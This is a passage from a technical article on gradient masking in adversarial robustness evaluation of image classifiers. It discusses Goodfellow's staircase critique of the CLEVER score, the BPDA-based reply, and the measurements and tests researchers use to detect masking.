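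Because of the zeros, the ResNet-20 kept 100% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, even when the attack could set every pixel to any value. No classifier can really withstand an attacker with that much freedom, who can simply replace a filled bubble with an empty one. When the experimenters used the difference between the logits as the loss instead, accuracy fell to zero.

Saturation inside the network is harder to avoid. A sigmoid unit outputs $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its derivative is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(z)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, which makes the computed derivative zero. If every path from the input to the logits passes through a unit saturated in this way, the computed logit gradients are also zero.

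A distorted surface has gradients of normal size or larger, but they point in a useless direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) plotted the loss of CIFAR-10 networks along the gradient direction. In masked networks, the loss rose sharply very close to the data point and then quickly fell again. An extreme case was a network trained on FGSM perturbations of 16/255. FGSM perturbations of that size raised its accuracy from 71% on clean test images to 88.5%, while projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced it to zero.

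The mean norm of this network's loss gradient was 0.74, compared with 0.008 for a network trained on PGD perturbations of the same size, so the gradient norm at the data point didn't make the masked network look robust. Single-step attacks made it look robust because they follow the direction of the gradient. The norm itself is misleading if the surface is instead flat near the data point and steep farther out, as in the one-dimensional example.

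| Form of masking | Gradient at the data point | Gradients sampled in a ball of radius 5 | Attack that follows the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to flat steps | Zero | Zero | Cannot start |
| Saturated softmax | Zero for the loss, correct for the logits | Zero for the loss wherever the network is very confident, correct for the logits | Fails with cross-entropy, works with logits |
| Saturated hidden units | Too small, even for the logits | Too small wherever the units stay saturated | Makes little or no progress |
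| Distorted surface near the data | Misleading direction, often a large norm | Little affected, because the samples land farther out | One step fails, repeated steps often succeed |

Slopes between distant pairs of points use only the network's outputs, so flat steps and saturated derivatives hardly affect them. In image space, however, these slopes greatly underestimate local sensitivity even without gradient masking.

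### Goodfellow's counterexample

Goodfellow starts with a network that is highly sensitive near some input, such as an ordinary image classifier without defences. He then places a rounding function in front of it, which acts on every pixel value $t$ separately:

$$T(t) = \frac{\lceil ct \rceil}{c} .$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so $T$ rounds each pixel value up to a multiple of $1/c$. With $c = 255$, $T$ doesn't change an 8-bit image, because its pixel values are already multiples of $1/255$. Any 8-bit adversarial image that fools the original network therefore also fools the combined network.

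CLEVER can't detect this. If $g$ is the original margin function, the combined one is $g(T(x))$, which is constant on each small box of inputs that $T$ rounds to the same image. The borders between the boxes have no volume, so a random point lands on one with probability zero. All 512,000 sampled gradients are therefore zero, and so is the estimate of $L$. Dividing the margin by zero gives no finite value, so the capped formula returns the highest possible score, the radius $R$.

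Goodfellow himself raises the objection that CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase isn't one. At the edge of a step, the output jumps by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance, so no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ exists.

To answer the objection, he replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous with a finite but very large $L$. As the ramps narrow, the probability that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one approaches zero. CLEVER then gives a nearly perfect score to a function that satisfies its assumptions.

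Goodfellow also argues that no function on a computer can satisfy CLEVER's conditions unless it is constant. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so any function it evaluates either stays constant or changes in small jumps. He gives saturated sigmoid units as an example of how this limited precision could cause an error in practice.

Goodfellow's last criticism is that CLEVER has no way to detect when its assumptions don't hold, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the gradients were useless. He allows that the score may be reasonable if the user knows what is causing the loss of gradient and can correct for it, for example by removing the staircase.

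### How narrow the ramps must be

Goodfellow's drawing shows each ramp taking up a fifth of a step. The accompanying formula gives the probability of a zero derivative for a single coordinate, but an image has thousands of coordinates, and a nonzero derivative in any one of them can reveal the ramps.

Let $s$ be the share of each step that the ramp takes up. In a ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR image, a typical pixel value moves by 0.09, or about 23 steps, so its position within a step is close to random. It lands on a flat part with probability $1-s$. All $d$ values land on flat parts with probability

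$$(1-s)^d ,$$

if we treat them as independent. With $s = 1/5$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this is about $10^{-298}$. A typical sample has some 600 of its 3,072 values on ramps. The ramps in Goodfellow's drawing would therefore hide nothing from CLEVER.

For $N$ samples, the probability that none touches a ramp is $(1-s)^{Nd}$, which is close to $e^{-sNd}$ when $s$ is small. With 512,000 samples, $Nd$ is about 1.6 billion, so all the sampled gradients are likely to be zero only if $s$ is below about $10^{-9}$.

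Each ramp rises by $1/c$ over a width of $s/c$, so its slope is $1/s$. By the chain rule, when a sampled point has a pixel value on a ramp, the partial derivative for that pixel is $1/s$ times that of the original network. It is zero when the value is on a flat part. The table applies this to a linear margin function whose partial derivatives are all equal and whose score without rounding would be 0.2. It uses the sampled maximum without the extreme-value fit.

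| Ramp share $s$ | Chance that all 512,000 gradients are zero | Resulting score, capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | practically none | about 0.09 |
| $10^{-6}$ | practically none | about 0.00001 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 21% | 5 if no sample touches a ramp, otherwise about 0.00000001 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 99.8% | almost always 5 |

As the ramps get narrower, the score stays too small, which is an error on the safe side, until the samples miss every ramp. The score then jumps to the maximum. Around $s = 10^{-9}$, the scores from two runs on the same image could differ by a factor of several hundred million.

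Goodfellow's argument holds for numbers of unlimited precision because, however many samples CLEVER takes, one can make the ramps narrow enough for the samples to miss them. At $s = 10^{-12}$, the true Lipschitz constant is $10^{12}$ times that of the original network, so the correct margin-over-Lipschitz bound is practically zero, yet CLEVER returns 5. Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly, or using a proven upper bound on it, would avoid this error.

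On a computer, the ramps don't solve the problem that Goodfellow introduced them for. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart between 0.5 and 1. A ramp with a share of $10^{-9}$ is only $4 \times 10^{-12}$ wide, so thousands of such ramps would fit between two neighbouring numbers. No pixel value in this range can land partway up the ramp, so the ramp is effectively a jump again. To be sure of containing one of these numbers, a ramp needs a share of at least about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. If all the ramps were that wide, 512,000 samples would touch them more than 20,000 times.

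So on a 32-bit computer, the case depends on the argument from finite precision. Taken literally, that argument is too broad, because it applies to every network, including those whose gradients are accurate. Backpropagation evaluates formulas for the derivatives rather than comparing rounded outputs at neighbouring points, so it usually gives good results even though the outputs change in tiny jumps. The real danger is that a formula itself returns zero, as it does for a rounding function or a saturated sigmoid. This part of Goodfellow's argument doesn't depend on the ramps or on the claim about all functions on computers.

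### The reply and its experiment

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, the paper that introduced the second-order score. They write that the concerns can be "safely eliminated" and give three reasons.

They point out that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. This is right, and it deals with the zeros in the ballot classifiers. But they also conclude that CLEVER is not subject to the saturation of sigmoid units. Goodfellow was writing about sigmoid units in the network, and if those units come before the logits, their saturation affects the logit gradients too.

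They also argue that CLEVER computes gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so it is likely to sample outside a small masked region around the data point. This is plausible for a distorted surface, but the samples also miss the region where the adversarial examples lie. And wide sampling doesn't help against rounding, because rounding produces flat steps everywhere.

For rounding, they use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The network runs forwards with the rounding step in place, but the backward pass treats that step as the identity function. If $T(x)$ is close to $x$, then

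$$\nabla_x\, g(T(x)) \approx \nabla g(u)\big|_{u = T(x)} .$$

To get each sample, one draws a random point, rounds it, and takes the norm of the original network's gradient at the rounded point. If a component doesn't resemble the identity, one substitutes a different smooth function that behaves like the component.

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, using 100 images and 200 batches of 1,024 samples. They tried two transformations: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and applying JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table gives average scores for the 2-norm.

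| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG compression | Perturbation found by Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

Without BPDA, bit-depth reduction would have produced only zero gradients and a maximal score. With BPDA, the scores stayed in the same range as before, and Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations don't make the network any more robust. They don't explain why the scores fell by 19% to 28%. One possible reason is that the network is less confident about degraded photographs, which would reduce the margin. Weng and colleagues report only one attack result per target class and no separate attacks on the transformed networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores for those networks are below the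 perturbations an attack would need.

The score with BPDA can also be wrong because BPDA measures the slope of the original network, while the prediction comes from the network with rounding. Suppose that $T$ rounds a single input number down to a multiple of 0.125, and that $g(u) = 0.1 - (u - 0.25)$. At $x_0 = 0.374$, the rounded value is 0.25 and the margin is 0.1. The slope of $g$ has magnitude 1 everywhere, so the score is 0.1. But at 0.375, only 0.001 away, the rounded value jumps to 0.375 and the margin drops to $-0.025$. The score is therefore 100 times too large, even though the gradients of the original network are exact.

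In an image, some of these errors would cancel under a random perturbation, but an attacker who knows the rounding step can pick out pixels close to a jump. The approximation $T(x) \approx x$ is also rough for 3-bit images, because removing five bits can change a pixel value by up to 0.12. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the total change is typically about 27 in the 2-norm, more than five times the radius in which CLEVER normally samples.

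BPDA is safer to use in an attack than in a Lipschitz estimate. The attacker runs the final image through the real network, and if the prediction changes, the image is an adversarial example no matter how inaccurate the gradients were. A Lipschitz estimate has no comparable check, so any error in the substituted gradients directly affects the score.

Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for network designers, who know how their network processes its input and can replace a step that masks gradients. They say Goodfellow's concern arises from black-box settings, where one estimates gradients by comparing outputs. But his example doesn't depend on black-box access, since backpropagation also returns a zero gradient for a rounding function.

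The reply therefore works for the staircase itself, roughly as Goodfellow had already allowed, because a user who knows about the masking step can bypass it. The reply says that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but it provides no way to detect that failure. The objection that CLEVER can fail silently therefore still stands, especially for masking that a network has learned, where there is no separate component to replace.

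### Measuring the masking itself

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs, which all come from comparing attacks:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
- an attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation sometimes fails;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss;
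- a larger permitted perturbation doesn't make the attack more successful.

Gomes objected that these signs mostly give yes-or-no answers and take a lot of computation, and looked for measurements of how strongly a network masks its gradients. The two that worked best were FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity. FGSM–PGD similarity is the cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. It is near 1 if the gradient at the data point already points toward a high loss, and near 0 if it doesn't. PGD collinearity is the average cosine between the perturbations at consecutive steps of PGD, so it is lower when the attack changes direction more.

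The table shows some of the results for CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks and the similarity use perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (WideResNet-28) | 28.0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.206 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.742 |
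| Gradient clipping in training | 54.0% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.101 |
| Jacobian penalty, strongest | 18.5% | 10.0% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.025 |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.022 |

Gomes treats a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign of masking. Across the networks, both measurements tended to be lower where this gap was larger. They also flagged Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence whose masking could not have been detected from the gradient norm alone, because its norm is almost the same as that of the network trained on PGD. The network with the Jacobian penalty had small gradients and no sign of masking, but AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 10%.

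However, the undefended network scored as low as the one trained on FGSM. A low similarity shows that the gradient at the data point is a poor guide, which is also true of many ordinary networks. It is evidence of masking only if the network also appears robust. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so they need to be compared with those of a robust network of the same type, and that the measurements are based on intuition and experiments rather than a theorem.

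In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested a similar measurement, the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of PGD. Two small networks had been trained to classify Fashion-MNIST images under adversarial perturbations, one with perturbations of up to 0.1 and the other up to 0.2. The first-step cosine averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Under attacks of size 0.2, the first network's accuracy was 8.4% and the second's was 68.2%, so the network with the less consistent gradients was far more robust. Durgule concludes that such measurements can't replace accuracy under attack and recommends using several together.

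This comparison is weaker than it looks. Durgule recorded the cosines during attacks of size 0.1, and at that size the two networks were about equally accurate (73.0% and 75.3%). The accuracies also come only from PGD. If the low cosine was a sign of masking, the 68.2% accuracy could be too high, and checking this would require an attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Warnings and planted adversarial examples

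Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic warnings. Two of them check the network before the attack starts. One reports an input gradient that is exactly zero or that the software can't compute. The other draws 100 points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and calculates

$$V = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{\ell_0 - \ell_i}{\ell_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big\},$$

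where $\ell_0$ is the loss at the image and $\ell_i$ the loss at the $i$-th point. It reports a problem if $V$ is at least 10%, because the loss then changes so erratically that its gradient is of little use. The other four warnings concern the attack itself, for instance that it stopped too early.

The warnings identified known failures. Defensive distillation triggered the zero-gradient warning, and switching the attack to logits lowered the network's accuracy from 95% to 1%. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the loss surface very rough, triggered the instability warning on all ten images checked. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of each image and making other corrections to the attack lowered the defended network's accuracy from 67% to 9%. Neither warning appeared for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

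The zero-gradient check would be easy to add to CLEVER, which already computes hundreds of thousands of gradients. It would expose Goodfellow's staircase and any version with ramps too narrow for the samples to hit. It would not detect gradients that are much too small but not zero. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of warnings doesn't prove that a network is robust, just as passing a software test doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

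Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took a more active approach. Their test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the permitted ball around an image, and others on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, with the image itself in the inner group. If this isn't possible, skip the image.
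4. Run the original attack on the new network. Each boundary point is an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed.

A purely random search is also run to see how difficult the test is. The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation, because an attack may find a planted example and still miss others.

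The same construction could test a sensitivity estimate such as CLEVER, whose score for the modified network is wrong if it exceeds the distance to a planted adversarial example. With Goodfellow's staircase in front of the network, the score would be 5 even though the planted example lies on the boundary of a much smaller ball. The evaluator could detect this error without knowing about the staircase. However, the test would miss masking in the last layer because it replaces that layer.

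### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations combine several checks for gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss in a plane through the image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes and local minima, strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was unreliable. *Keep It Real* (2025) used random noise as a control when attacking defences that compress images. Against one of them, noise worked about as well as the real gradient, so the gradient contained little useful information.

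In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing attacks by their measured performance. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, because a poor implementation can make a network look robust even when its gradients are fine.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes screening networks for gradient masking before running compute-heavy attacks, and reports that 92% of the cases its software flagged were correct. This figure comes from the software's own developer and doesn't show how many masked networks the screening missed. Talluri also notes that no single procedure yet covers both deterministic and randomised defences. The gradient of a randomised defence changes each time the network runs, so testing one requires many draws, and a single draw can make the defence look much stronger than it is.
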